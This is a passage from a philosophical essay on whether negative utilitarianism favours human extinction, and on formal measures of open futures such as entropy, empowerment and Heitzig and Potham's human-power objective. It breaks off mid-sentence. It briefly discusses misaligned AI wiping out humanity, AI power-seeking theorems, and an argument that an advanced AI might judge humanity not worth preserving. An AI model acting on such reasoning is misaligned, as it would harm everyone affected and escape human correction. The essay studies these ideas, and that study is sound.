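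The comparison works best against someone who accepts the total view and objects to negative utilitarianism because it requires killing people. It works less well against someone who objects that negative utilitarianism ranks an empty world above the garden even if nobody kills anyone. Replacement, unlike extinction, also leaves a world with somebody in it. Knutsson concentrates on killing and treats the complaint that negative utilitarianism gives suffering too much weight as a separate objection. He is also comparing consequentialist theories with one another, so his reply does not answer someone who rejects both theories because killing everyone would violate people's rights.

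### A risk-averse total view

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, describes another way the total view can favour extinction, this time without replacements. He considers four possible futures for humanity: a long happy one, a middling one, extinction within a century, and a long miserable one. You can do nothing, give money to a Happy Future Fund that tries to secure a long happy future, or give it to a Quiet End Foundation that works towards a painless end.

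Efforts to secure a long happy future might make the future long without making it happy. Pettigrew compares this to research in which virologists make viruses more dangerous to prepare for natural mutations, and so create something that could escape or be misused. He therefore assumes that the Happy Future Fund also raises the probability of the long miserable future, but only by a third as much as it raises the probability of the long happy one. The Quiet End Foundation makes extinction more likely and reduces the probability of each of the other futures equally.

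The following numbers are invented, and the changes in probability are much larger than any donation could produce. The long happy future has a utility of 100, the middling future 10, extinction 0 and the long miserable future −100.

| Option | Happy | Middling | Extinction | Miserable | Expected utility | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 13.0 | −12.9 |
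| Happy Future Fund | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 15.2 | −13.0 |
| Quiet End Foundation | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 12.8 | −10.3 |

Expected utility is the sum of each future's utility multiplied by its probability. By that measure, the Happy Future Fund is best and the Quiet End Foundation worst. The last column uses a theory that Pettigrew takes from the philosopher Lara Buchak. In this theory, the value of an option is the utility of its worst outcome plus each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. For a risk-averse person the weight is smaller than the probability, and here it is the probability squared.

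If you do nothing, the worst outcome is −100. The probability of doing at least as well as extinction is 0.9, so we add 0.9² × 100. The probability of at least a middling future is 0.5, which adds 0.5² × 10, and the probability of a long happy future is 0.2, which adds 0.2² × 90. The total is −12.9. When we do the same for the other options, the order reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes first.

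The result depends on the numbers as well as on the rule. If the long miserable future were worse than −180, even expected utility would rank the Quiet End Foundation first. Pettigrew acknowledges that some people think pain can be worse than pleasure can be good, and that this might change the expected utility ranking.

In *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (*The Monist*, 2024), Pettigrew argues that morality requires a risk-averse rule. In the draft, he says we should combine the attitudes to risk of everyone our choice affects, giving more weight to the more risk-averse. He doesn't tell readers to join the Quiet End Foundation. Many will take the result as a reason to reject the consequentialism or the theory of value behind it, but Pettigrew stays agnostic about what to conclude.

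In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) dispute the rule, partly because our choices affect which people will exist and what attitudes to risk they will have. They imagine that you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your thirties. The first is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and will grow up risk-averse. The second is certain to be merely satisfied, but will grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude favours the safer choice of having the second, while the second child's attitude favours the gamble of having the first. Whichever you choose, the rule implies that you should have chosen otherwise.

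They also argue that hastening extinction may be a poor way to avoid a long miserable future, even if we should be risk-averse. One could instead work to prevent the possible causes of that future, such as permanent totalitarianism. On the total view, a given reduction in the probability of misery is better if it makes the happy and middling futures more likely than if it makes extinction more likely. A strict negative utilitarian can't make this argument, because even a happy future would probably contain some suffering.

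Pettigrew's argument therefore adds to Knutsson's comparison only for those who accept a risk-averse rule. A total utilitarian who maximises expected utility can reject the argument, whereas the strict view's conclusion does not depend on a theory of risk.

### What human extinction would leave behind

Another reply is that an empty world would be best but we could not bring one about. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite an estimate of about 10,000 wild vertebrates for every human. If only humans died, there would be room for more wild animals, and nobody would be left to help them. Knutsson adds that beings who can suffer might evolve again even if every sentient being on Earth died. A new civilisation might arise and spread through space, or one from elsewhere might take over regions that our descendants would otherwise have reached.

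Extinction would also prevent suffering. Humans and their descendants could not spread it beyond Earth, and a later civilisation might not have time to develop before Earth became uninhabitable. Knutsson lists considerations on both sides without trying to add them up.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of humanity's future lies in scenarios where our descendants colonise space, because those scenarios contain most of the beings who might exist. From a strongly "disvalue-focused" view, which gives much more importance to preventing bad things than to creating good ones, colonisation looks bad if the universe would otherwise stay empty. But another civilisation might colonise it instead. They think that civilisation would probably share fewer of our values, so people who are pessimistic about human colonisation should be more pessimistic about the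 alternative.

An example with invented numbers shows what this argument requires under their algebra. Suppose that our descendants would create 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering in space. If humans die out, there is a 30% chance that another civilisation will colonise space instead, creating 50 units of happiness and suffering combined. If a tenth of that is suffering, as with our descendants, the expected suffering after human extinction is 1.5 units (30% of 5). If all of it is suffering, the expected amount is 15 units, which is more than the 10 our descendants would cause. In this example, human survival leads to less suffering only if suffering makes up more than two thirds of what the other civilisation creates.

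Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect other civilisations to be worse on average than ours at producing value and avoiding disvalue, but also to contain less value and less disvalue. They assume for simplicity that optimists and pessimists would rank possible futures the same way, but admit that they may not. Strict negative utilitarians would often disagree with optimists about the ranking, because they would prefer a civilisation with almost no feeling to a flourishing one with some misery in it.

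Humans might also help beings who already suffer elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use what they call wild guesses to estimate whether this could make survival worthwhile from a disvalue-focused view. They put a 20% probability on the universe already containing things we would care about on reflection, and suppose that future people would then spend 25% of their altruistic resources on reducing existing disvalue. They also suppose that future people would spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on the opposite ones, such as cruelty for its own sake. The expected reduction in disvalue is then about 5% of altruistic resources (20% of 25%), and the expected creation is 2.5% (one fortieth), so humanity would relieve twice as much disvalue as it caused.

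They describe this ratio of two to one as an upper bound, because there might not be enough existing disvalue to use up the resources. The result also depends heavily on the ratio of 40 to 1. At 10 to 1, people would create about 10% and relieve 4.5%. The two amounts are equal at 21 to 1, and nobody knows whether the true ratio is higher or lower.

A more serious problem is that the estimate counts only new disvalue that people create on purpose. Elsewhere in the article, Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that some of the most discussed risks of vast future suffering are side effects, as when powerful agents use sentient beings as tools without caring how they feel. Their present-day example is factory farming, which people developed to produce meat and not to hurt animals. If such side effects were even a few percent as large as the deliberate efforts in the estimate, they could cancel the benefit.

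Future people might also fail to reduce suffering even if they mean well. Brauner and Grosse-Holz cite Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, who has considered the possibility that fundamental physics involves sentience. He expects that even if future people came to care about this, they would be more likely to make physics livelier than to reduce the suffering in it.

Finally, Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that many measures to prevent extinction from pandemics or nuclear war also prevent catastrophes that humanity would survive. Such catastrophes are far more likely than extinction and could leave survivors with worse values and less able to cooperate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing them adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction. International cooperation could also help by making wars and arms races less likely.

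They conclude that efforts to reduce extinction risk are positive in expectation on most consequentialist views. On the most sceptical view they can construct, which focuses strongly on disvalue and leaves little room for changes of mind, targeted efforts look "somewhat unexciting or neutral". Work on misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with ours) is an exception. Such an AI might wipe out humanity and then colonise space itself, perhaps creating many suffering minds as tools. Preventing this could reduce suffering even if human extinction by itself would not increase it.

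People with suffering-focused views disagree about the value of preventing extinction. Lukas Gloor thinks that, apart from work on AI alignment, it is an unpromising goal for someone who mainly wants to prevent bad outcomes, and that some of this work may be harmful by that standard. He tentatively judges that greater stability and better values do not make up for the increased chance of suffering on a cosmic scale. Tomasik has become less hopeful that preventing catastrophes reduces suffering, since some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, could cause complete extinction. David Pearce is more favourable to human survival because he thinks that only humans or their successors could phase out cruelty in the rest of the living world.

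These estimates make it doubtful that a negative utilitarian should want humans to die out, but they don't answer the argument as R. N. Smart and his successors intended it. Smart's example can be changed so that the weapon ends all sentient life everywhere and prevents it from arising again, which leaves no animals or alien civilisations to consider. Side effects such as better international cooperation are reasons to work to prevent extinction, but they don't affect whether extinction itself would be worse than survival.

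### The choice that survivors keep

If humanity survives, it can still choose extinction later should it decide that would be better, whereas extinction now would be irreversible. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value", and it may give a negative utilitarian a reason to wait.

On the strict view, the value of keeping options open cannot justify delaying extinction if extinction would painlessly end all suffering. Suppose that we can end all sentient life today or leave the decision to wiser people a century from now. Ending it today scores zero. If we wait, we must subtract the suffering of the intervening century and any that comes later. The wiser people might abolish suffering and let everyone live, but that would not raise the score, so waiting could equal extinction today only if nobody suffered in the meantime. An option is valuable because it might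 lead to something better than we could get at once, and on the strict view nothing is better than zero.

The position changes if extinction leaves suffering behind. Suppose that it would leave wild animals with total suffering of 100. If humans survive, there is a probability *q* that they will reduce this by 60, to 40. Otherwise they will add 20, making 120. The expected suffering if humans survive is

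40*q* + 120(1 − *q*) = 120 − 80*q*.

The expected suffering is less than 100 when *q* is greater than 0.25. If *q* is 0.5, for example, it is 80, so survival is better even for someone who gives happiness no weight.

So far the survivors have had no choice to make. But if they find that they are about to add 20 to the suffering, they might be able to die out instead and leave it at 100. If they always did so, the expected suffering would be 40*q* + 100(1 − *q*), or 100 − 60*q*, and survival would be better at any probability above zero. But people who are about to add to the suffering of animals may not care about it enough to die out. If the chance that they would do so were only one in ten, the threshold would fall only slightly, from 0.25 to about 0.23.

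Brauner and Grosse-Holz think option value is small for much the same reason. They consider the choice of whether to colonise space, which is less drastic than a choice to die out. To make that choice better than we could, future people would need better values or a better understanding of what colonisation would be like. They would also have to act on their conclusion despite economic incentives, and coordinate well enough that nobody colonised space anyway. People who could do all this would probably colonise space in a fairly good way if they did it at all. Most of the expected disvalue comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who would not use the option to prevent it.

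They illustrate this with made-up values. Suppose we think that, after ideal reflection, we are equally likely to hold a disvalue-focused view or a balanced one, and that the future is equally likely to be in the hands of indifferent people or good ones. On the disvalue-focused view, colonisation is worth −100 under indifferent people and −10 under good people. On the balanced view, the figures are −5 and 100. If good people discover that the disvalue-focused view is correct, they will refrain from colonising, which turns the −10 into 0. If each of the four combinations has a probability of one quarter, this raises the expected value from −3.75 to −1.25. The worst possibility, −100, remains because indifferent people would still colonise.

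In a separate model, the value of the future ranges from −0.9 to 0.9 with 90% confidence, and option value comes to 0.07. The authors say option value would be higher for someone who is uncertain mainly about morality and trusts future people to think well about it, and lower for someone who is sure of their moral view and doubts that future people will be altruistic. A committed strict negative utilitarian who expects others to go on valuing happiness is close to the second case.

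### Cooperation, uncertainty and consent

Several of these writers give priority to reducing suffering but advise against seeking extinction. Pearce does not think it "ethically fruitful to contemplate destroying human civilisation". Tomasik says that negative utilitarians should concentrate on projects that more clearly reduce suffering. Knutsson's rejection of violence, mentioned earlier, also weighs against seeking extinction.

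One practical reason is that people with different values do better by cooperating. Knutsson, drawing on Tomasik, thinks that negative and traditional utilitarians have strong tactical reasons to accommodate other people's wishes so that they can at least achieve their most important goals. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, so a group that tried to end it would lose the help it needs for anything else. Suppose a group could reduce suffering by 10 units with other people's help, or attempt an extinction that would reduce it by 100 units but has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. The attempt has an expected benefit of 0.1 units, and by making it the group would lose nearly all of the 10. The attempt would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 10%.

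Knutsson also describes an argument based on the work of Caspar Oesterheld. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason as you do but have other values. On some theories of rational choice, your decision is evidence about theirs. If you decide to kill everyone on your planet for the sake of your values, you should think it more likely that these agents will do things you would consider equally terrible for the sake of their own values. Even a small change in your estimate could matter if there are enough such agents. Knutsson thinks this argument is as useful to traditional utilitarians as to negative ones.

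Both arguments work only if some agents survive. If a single act ended all sentient life everywhere, there would be no allies left to withdraw their help and no distant agents left to make similar choices. Cooperation is a good reason for actual negative utilitarians not to plot against humanity, but it doesn't answer their critics' imaginary case.

Attempts to cause extinction could also make suffering worse. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think that humanity is unlikely to die out voluntarily, because so many people want children. Les Knight, who founded the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, concedes that its goal would require everyone to comply and nobody to have an accidental pregnancy. Someone who wanted to hasten extinction would probably have to use means such as severe climate change or weapons for a future war between great powers. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that this could increase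 the risk of a long, miserable future, which a strict negative utilitarian has strong reason to fear.

Moral uncertainty gives a different kind of reason, because it applies to people who think negative utilitarianism is probably true but are not sure. In the garden, painless extinction is better than survival by 2 on the strict view and worse by 8 on the total view. Someone who divides their confidence between these theories, and treats a unit of value as equally important on both, should prefer extinction only if their confidence in the strict view is above 80%. It is controversial whether we can compare units across theories like this, and in the open hell extinction is better on both theories anyway. But because extinction is irreversible, people who doubt their own theory have a reason to wait that cannot come from the theory itself. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accordingly find more option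 value for people who expect their moral views to change.

Consent may set another limit. Pettigrew imagines a lead hiker who must decide whether to keep climbing in bad weather for a view and cannot consult the others on the rope. Some of them are known to dislike risk. He thinks the hiker should turn back, because the group's attitudes to risk should count and the cautious ones should count for more. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find it more natural to say that the hiker has a duty not to impose a significant risk of harm on people who have not agreed to it. Such a duty would also explain why you may give someone a raffle ticket instead of its cash value without asking how they feel about risk, since the ticket cannot harm them. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh claim only that the duty fits common intuitions better than Pettigrew's rule does, not that it exists.

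If there is a duty not to harm people without their consent, it would seem to rule out attempts to kill everyone, since most people have not agreed to die. A strict negative utilitarian could reply that a painless death isn't a harm, or that future people have not agreed to suffer either. Neither reply would persuade someone who thinks killing wrongs a person regardless of how much suffering it prevents.

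A negative utilitarian could adopt a rule against killing because people who follow such rules usually bring about less suffering. Many traditional utilitarians defend ordinary moral rules this way. Knutsson finds this reply unsatisfactory for both theories. The rule may stop most people from killing everyone, but the act would still be right whenever it had the best results. It might also be best for at least one person, such as a president or a dictator, to be prepared to kill everyone in special circumstances. A prohibition that holds even then has to be a separate moral principle, which Knutsson's criterion does not allow.

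## How the set of reachable futures is measured

The example with four worlds used the simplest futures measure, a count of live futures. Economists, physicists and AI researchers have proposed several other ways to measure how much a situation leaves open. All of them start from a description of which situations can lead to which others. They give different results partly because some measure what could happen, while others measure what somebody could bring about.

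The differences are easier to see in an example where a person stands in a hall with four levers. Each lever opens the door to a different room, and the person will end up in exactly one. In other versions, the levers have no labels, or they do nothing and chance decides which door opens.

### Counting options

Counting takes a list of options and returns their number. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible axioms force us to count if we want to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer. The options exclude one another, and a person can have any of them by choosing it. The axioms are:

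1. Any two sets with one option each offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice.
2. Adding a second option to a set with one option increases freedom.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

The proof also assumes that the ranking is transitive. Suppose the rooms are a library, a kitchen, a studio and a cellar.

1. By the first axiom, {library} and {studio} are equal. By the third, they remain equal when we add the kitchen to both, so {library, kitchen} equals {studio, kitchen}.
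2. In the same way, {kitchen} equals {cellar}, and adding the studio to both makes {kitchen, studio} equal to {cellar, studio}.
3. By transitivity, {library, kitchen} equals {studio, cellar}. These pairs have no room in common, and the same method works for any two pairs.
4. By the second axiom, {library, kitchen} is better than {library}. Adding the studio to both makes {library, kitchen, studio} better than {library, studio}. Since all pairs are equal, these three rooms are better than any pair.

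Repeating these steps for larger sets shows that sets of equal size are equally good and that a larger set is always better than a smaller one. According to the survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, the economists Jones and Sugden introduced the first axiom and many related ideas nearly a decade earlier.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle". One can take their theorem as a reason to doubt its axioms, and Amartya Sen rejects the first axiom because it ignores what people prefer. The theorem covers only sets with at least one option. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, adds the empty set and by convention ranks it below all others. If we apply the theorem to futures, extinction therefore ranks last because of this convention.

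Options also differ from futures when several people are choosing. *Ranking Sets of Objects* points out that one person's options are hard to identify if they depend on what other people do. If two people can trade, for example, each can be sure of having only the goods they already own. Counting every future that can happen avoids this problem, but the count no longer measures anybody's freedom.

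We also have to decide when two options are different enough to count as two. A later rule by the same economists, which Ryan describes, sorts the options into as few groups as possible and counts the groups. Any two options in a group must be similar. If the library resembles the studio and the studio resembles the cellar, but the library does not resemble the cellar, the three rooms form two groups. In the four-world example, the open hell has 64 futures. If we regarded them all as similar because they are all terrible, they would count as one, the same as in the settled good world.

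When there are infinitely many options, we need a measure other than a count. *Ranking Sets of Objects* describes one alternative, which is to rank sets by volume. A single option then has size zero, like a point on a line.

### The entropy of possible paths

A count gives a future with a one-in-a-million probability the same weight as one that is almost certain. Entropy takes the probabilities into account. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, apply it to the paths that a physical system could follow from its present state up to a time limit τ. They define the causal path entropy of a present state *X* as

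S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(x(t) | x(0)) ln Pr(x(t) | x(0)) Dx(t).

Here x(t) is a path, x(0) is its starting point, and Pr(x(t) | x(0)) is the probability of that path given the starting point. The integral runs over all possible paths. Boltzmann's constant, k_B, puts the result in physical units.

If there are finitely many paths, the integral becomes a sum. With k_B set to 1, four equally likely paths have an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. If one path has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is only about 0.17, roughly that of 1.2 equally likely paths. If one path is certain, the entropy is zero.

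The entropy in turn defines a force:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇_X S_c(X, τ), evaluated at the present state X₀.

The gradient, written ∇, points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest. The "causal path temperature", T_c, sets the strength of the force. A system under this force moves towards states from which its later paths are more varied. If the system and its surroundings are deterministic, only one path leads from each state, so the force vanishes. It also vanishes as the time limit shrinks to zero, or if the system behaves the same way wherever it is.

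Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated the force in four simple mechanical systems with random jolts from a heat source.

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the place farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole upright and kept it balanced. From that position, the cart could move the pole to any other angle with little energy.
- A disc too large to enter a tube knocked a smaller disc into it. The smaller disc freed a third disc inside, which the first could then push around. This puzzle resembled tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows.
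- Two discs in separate compartments pulled on both ends of a string together and brought an object within reach, as in tests of cooperation between animals.

The simulation gave the discs no goal such as freeing an object, but it calculated the force for them, so they did not have to discover it. Unlike an ordinary mechanical force, which depends on present conditions, this one depends on everything that might happen up to time τ. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents could estimate it by sampling possible histories from a learned model of their world, which already requires considerable intelligence. The puzzles also favoured the method. In the string puzzle, for instance, Wissner-Gross and Freer chose masses and drag forces that made pulling together much more effective than pulling alone. The interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the time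 limit long enough.

Path entropy does not distinguish choice from chance. If the person in the hall pulls a lever at random, the four rooms are equally likely and the entropy over rooms is ln 4. The entropy is also ln 4 if the levers do nothing and the doors open at random.

### Empowerment

Empowerment makes this distinction. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005, using an idea from the engineering of communication. The capacity of a channel is the greatest amount of information that a sender can reliably pass through it. Empowerment treats the world as a channel from an agent's actions to what the agent later observes. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) gives a standard definition, which we can write as

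E_k(s) = max I(A; O | S = s).

*A* is a sequence of *k* actions starting in state *s*, and *O* is the observation that follows them. The mutual information *I* measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. Empowerment is the maximum of *I* over all probability distributions on the possible action sequences. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) explains that taking the maximum makes empowerment a property of the state alone, regardless of what the agent goes on to do.

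Mutual information is our uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the actions. In a deterministic world, the actions determine the outcome, so mutual information equals our uncertainty about the outcome. With *n* reachable outcomes, this is greatest when all are equally likely, and it is then log₂ *n* bits. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) uses this form of the capacity, the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent's action sequences can produce.

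The four working levers therefore give the person log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Levers that do nothing give zero bits, even though the person could still end up in any of the four rooms. Unreliable levers fall in between. With two levers and two rooms, empowerment is 1 bit if the levers are perfectly reliable, but about 0.53 bits if each lever opens the intended door 90% of the time and the other door 10% of the time.

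Empowerment can also depend on when the agent has to decide. In the original definition, the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action may depend on what has happened so far, and counts influence over the whole course of events instead of only the final state. Empowerment in this version is at least as high as in the original. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two levers opens which of two doors. Someone who must choose a lever before the toss has no influence over where they end up, but someone who can see the coin first has full control, which is 1 bit of empowerment.

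Someone also has to choose which outcomes matter. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. If the sensor registers only temperature and all four rooms are equally warm, the levers give zero bits. The paper also notes that the formula for one agent does not extend directly to several interacting agents. A similar problem arose in defining one person's options when those options depend on other people's actions.

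Because empowerment uses a logarithm, it is not a measure in the mathematical sense introduced earlier. Two separate sets of four outcomes have 2 bits each, but the combined set of eight has 3 bits, not 4. A situation with exactly one possible outcome has zero bits, so a score of zero does not necessarily mean that no future is left.

In a deterministic world, the number of reachable outcomes and its logarithm rank situations in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. In the four-world example, the garden has 16 live futures, the open hell has 64, and the settled good world has one. An even chance of the open hell or the settled good world gives an average of 32.5 futures, so someone who maximises the expected count should choose that gamble over a guaranteed garden. The gamble's average logarithm is 3 bits, compared with 4 for the garden, so someone who maximises the expected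 logarithm should choose the garden.

### Power to achieve many goals

None of these measures refers to goals. Another way to measure power is to average how well an agent could achieve each of many possible goals from a given situation. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and his colleagues developed a measure of this kind.

In a simplified version, we give each of the four rooms a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and assume that the person knows the values and which lever opens which door. Someone who can choose the best room gets 0.8 on average. Someone sent to a room at random gets 0.5 on average, the same as someone who can reach only one room. In general, the average with *n* rooms to choose from is n/(n + 1). A second room raises the average from 0.5 to 0.67, while a 64th adds almost nothing. The result also depends on which goals we include. If three of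 the rooms always had a value of zero, access to them would add nothing.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a related measure of how many goals a person can effectively achieve. They want an AI system to increase people's power without having to guess what those people want. The calculation for each person has four steps.

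1. List the goals the person might have. Each goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as being in the library.
2. For each goal, estimate the probability that the person would achieve it if they had it. The estimate takes account of their habits and mental limits, what they know, and how others behave.
3. Raise each probability to a power ζ greater than 1, and add up the results.
4. Take the logarithm to base 2, so that the answer is in bits.

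The exponent ζ gives more weight to outcomes that can be reached reliably. If ζ is 2, a choice between two certain outcomes gives 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit after taking the base-2 logarithm. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives 4 × (½)² = 1, which is zero bits.

The table compares the measures in four versions of the hall. The entropy column is based only on which room the person reaches if they pull a lever at random. The last column uses the 2025 formula with ζ = 2 and one goal for each of the four rooms.

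| The hall | Rooms reachable | Entropy (bits) | Empowerment (bits) | Average over goals | Human power (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four labelled levers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Four unlabelled levers | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | −2 |
| Chance picks one of four rooms | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Only one room is reachable | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing the labels leaves empowerment unchanged, because each lever still leads to its own room. But someone who wants the library now has only a one-in-four chance of reaching it, so the measure of human power falls from 2 bits to −2. Under this measure, an AI system has a reason to label its buttons properly, one of the effects Heitzig and Potham wanted.

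The last two rows affect how the four worlds compare. A count of futures favors the garden over the settled good world by 16 to 1. But if we treat each of the garden's futures as a goal, and chance alone decides which one happens, with all equally likely, the same formula gives the garden −4 bits and the settled good world zero. Whether openness is an advantage then depends on whether anyone controls what happens.

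A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), derives the formula for one person's power from axioms, much as Pattanaik and Xu did for counting. Under one axiom, adding an unreachable goal doesn't change the person's power. Under another, power increases if the person becomes less able to achieve an already unlikely goal and equally more able to achieve a likelier one. Under a third, power adds up across situations that don't interact. Together with four other axioms, these imply that the formula must be the logarithm of a sum of terms, each raised to the same exponent above 1.

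The axioms do not fully determine how to score a single goal, and Heitzig and Potham describe their rule as a pragmatic choice. They score a goal by the probability of reaching it, discounted so that later success counts for less. They also require that every state, including the person's current one, satisfy at least one possible goal. This prevents a person's power from falling below zero, which was possible in the 2025 version.

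They then combine the power of different people. If *I* is one person's power in bits, the combined power is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over all the people in the model and ξ sets the degree of aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined power of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, it is about −0.09, although the total number of bits is the same. And if one of two people with 2 bits each loses a single bit, no gain for the other, however large, can make up for it.

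In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham assess the long term by giving each moment a penalty, which is larger when combined power is lower. They add up these penalties, giving less weight to later moments, average over the ways events could unfold, and convert the result back into a measure of power. The AI system then favours actions that lead to higher long-term power, but it doesn't always choose the one with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham give the risks of over-optimisation as the reason.

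Heitzig and Potham use simplified situations to argue that such a system would have reasons to follow orders, accept correction, avoid irreversible changes and share resources fairly. They leave empirical tests to a companion paper. In 2025 they suggested that maximising human power in this way might be safer than having an AI system maximise utility directly.

Because the formula adds up negative terms, it gives odd results if we use it to compare populations of different sizes. With ξ = 1, a single person with 2 bits has a combined power of 2, while two such people have a combined power of 1. Each additional person adds a negative term unless their power is infinite, and so does each additional moment. Strict negative utilitarianism is similar, since another life can add suffering to the total but its happiness can never reduce that total. Heitzig and Potham define their formula for a given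 set of people, so this is not an objection to their use of it. But a theory that rewards open options doesn't necessarily favour the continuation of life.

### Describing behaviour, reaching goals and judging outcomes

Measures like these have three uses, only one of which conflicts with negative utilitarianism. Wissner-Gross and Freer offer causal path entropy as a possible general model of adaptive behaviour. If they are right, intelligent agents tend to keep many paths open. It doesn't follow that the world is better when they do, so a negative utilitarian could accept the model without changing any moral view.

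Keeping options open can also be a means to an end. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, quotes a 2021 theorem by Turner and colleagues that in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategy for most possible goals tends to keep a range of options available. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the broader claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for prediction.

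Uncertainty is another instrumental reason not to close off futures too early, because an agent may not be able to predict what it will need or value later. One can extend this argument to advanced AI systems and conclude that they should preserve humanity, because people are a source of new ideas and possibilities. But the same argument would count against preserving humanity if such a system decided that people were closing off more futures than they opened.

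Instrumental reasons for keeping options open also weaken as uncertainty disappears. Ryan describes a theorem by the economist David Kreps for cases where a set of options is only as good as its best option. Adding an inferior option then makes no difference, whereas if the options are simply counted, every addition is an improvement. This is why strict negative utilitarianism gives no reason to delay a painless end to all suffering just to keep options open.

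*Ranking Sets of Objects* lists several reasons to value freedom, some of them instrumental. Freedom lets people adapt when their preferences change, and John Stuart Mill thought that it promotes a diverse society and that making choices develops our faculties. But Robert Nozick held that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plan, which makes freedom valuable in itself. Someone can agree with Nozick and still think that suffering matters. Giving openness any moral weight of its own conflicts with strict negative utilitarianism, and the conflict is sharpest if only openness counts.

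Heitzig and Potham hope that their proposed objective would promote wellbeing and safety, so designers could adopt it as a means to those ends. The AI system itself, however, would pursue human power as its only objective. It could behave like an agent that treated human power as the sole moral standard, even if nobody involved believed that it was.

Open defences of reachable futures as a moral standard are rare. Two examples are an unsigned essay and a draft paper, neither peer-reviewed. The essay, *Maximizing Possible Futures*, takes the idea from Wissner-Gross and proposes it as the correct utility function for ethics. In its view, an agent should work out which states of its environment each course of action could lead to, then choose the course that leads to the most. The essay compares this to a chess program that prefers a position with 30 available moves to one with 10.

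The essay begins by objecting to utilitarianism. If pleasure were all that mattered, the author argues, it would be good for everyone to take a large dose of heroin and die. Concern for the suffering of animals might lead us to kill the human race. Maximising possible futures is supposed to avoid such conclusions and to explain many ordinary moral judgments. When someone dies, for example, we lose every future in which that person is alive and well. Health and education allow people to do more, and settling other planets makes more states available. But the rule allows an agent to destroy an old part of a system if the resources in that part would open up more possibilities elsewhere.

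The main argument is based on evolution. Eating and raising children feel good because these feelings helped our genes to survive, so, according to this argument, our feelings are rough guides to what increases future possibilities. But natural selection favours genes that leave copies of themselves, which is different from keeping many futures open. Even if the two always went together, this would explain why we have these feelings without showing that the number of possible futures is what makes an outcome good.

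Usk (2026), in *Ethophysics*, proposes a more elaborate standard. In a note on the draft, Usk says that the AI model Claude summarised earlier drafts, which Usk then reviewed and added to. The theory pictures the future as a tree, in which each state branches into the states that can follow it. A branch has "collapsed" if it stops producing new possibilities. The basic score of a state is

η = (successors that have not collapsed) / (all successors).

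A further formula multiplies this score by the average score of the successors, then does the same for their successors, and so on without end. Usk claims that an AI system maximising the result would have no incentive to close off futures.

The basic score is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how many futures there are. A state with two successors, both still open, scores 1, while a state with 1,000 successors, of which 900 are open, scores only 0.9. Because of the repeated multiplication, if one successor in ten is a dead end at every stage, the score falls by at least a tenth with each step further ahead. It approaches zero even though the number of open branches keeps growing.

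Usk also requires that the system not forcibly change other agents' histories, that it be able to reverse any collapse it causes, and that its own influence shrink over time. Usk says that these rules follow from the structure of the tree, but the prohibition on force does not follow from the score, since forcing one agent could keep more branches open for others. The prohibition on force works more like the separate prohibition on killing that Knutsson's criterion excludes.

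Usk argues that suffering a person can never leave is a collapse of options, so the theory forbids it. It permits suffering that a person can leave, and people may choose it. This addresses some of negative utilitarians' concerns, but the theory treats being trapped as the wrong, rather than the suffering itself. Agony that will certainly end counts against an outcome only if it closes off other options.

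Neither proposal limits its count to futures with sentient life. *Maximizing Possible Futures* counts states of the environment, and a lifeless planet can be in many different states. Usk gives moral standing to anything with a history of branching possibilities, including bacteria.

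## Why extinction gets measure zero, and when it does not

In the example with four worlds, extinction scored zero because it had no live futures to count. Someone might report this by saying that extinction has measure zero, but the phrase can make any of three claims:

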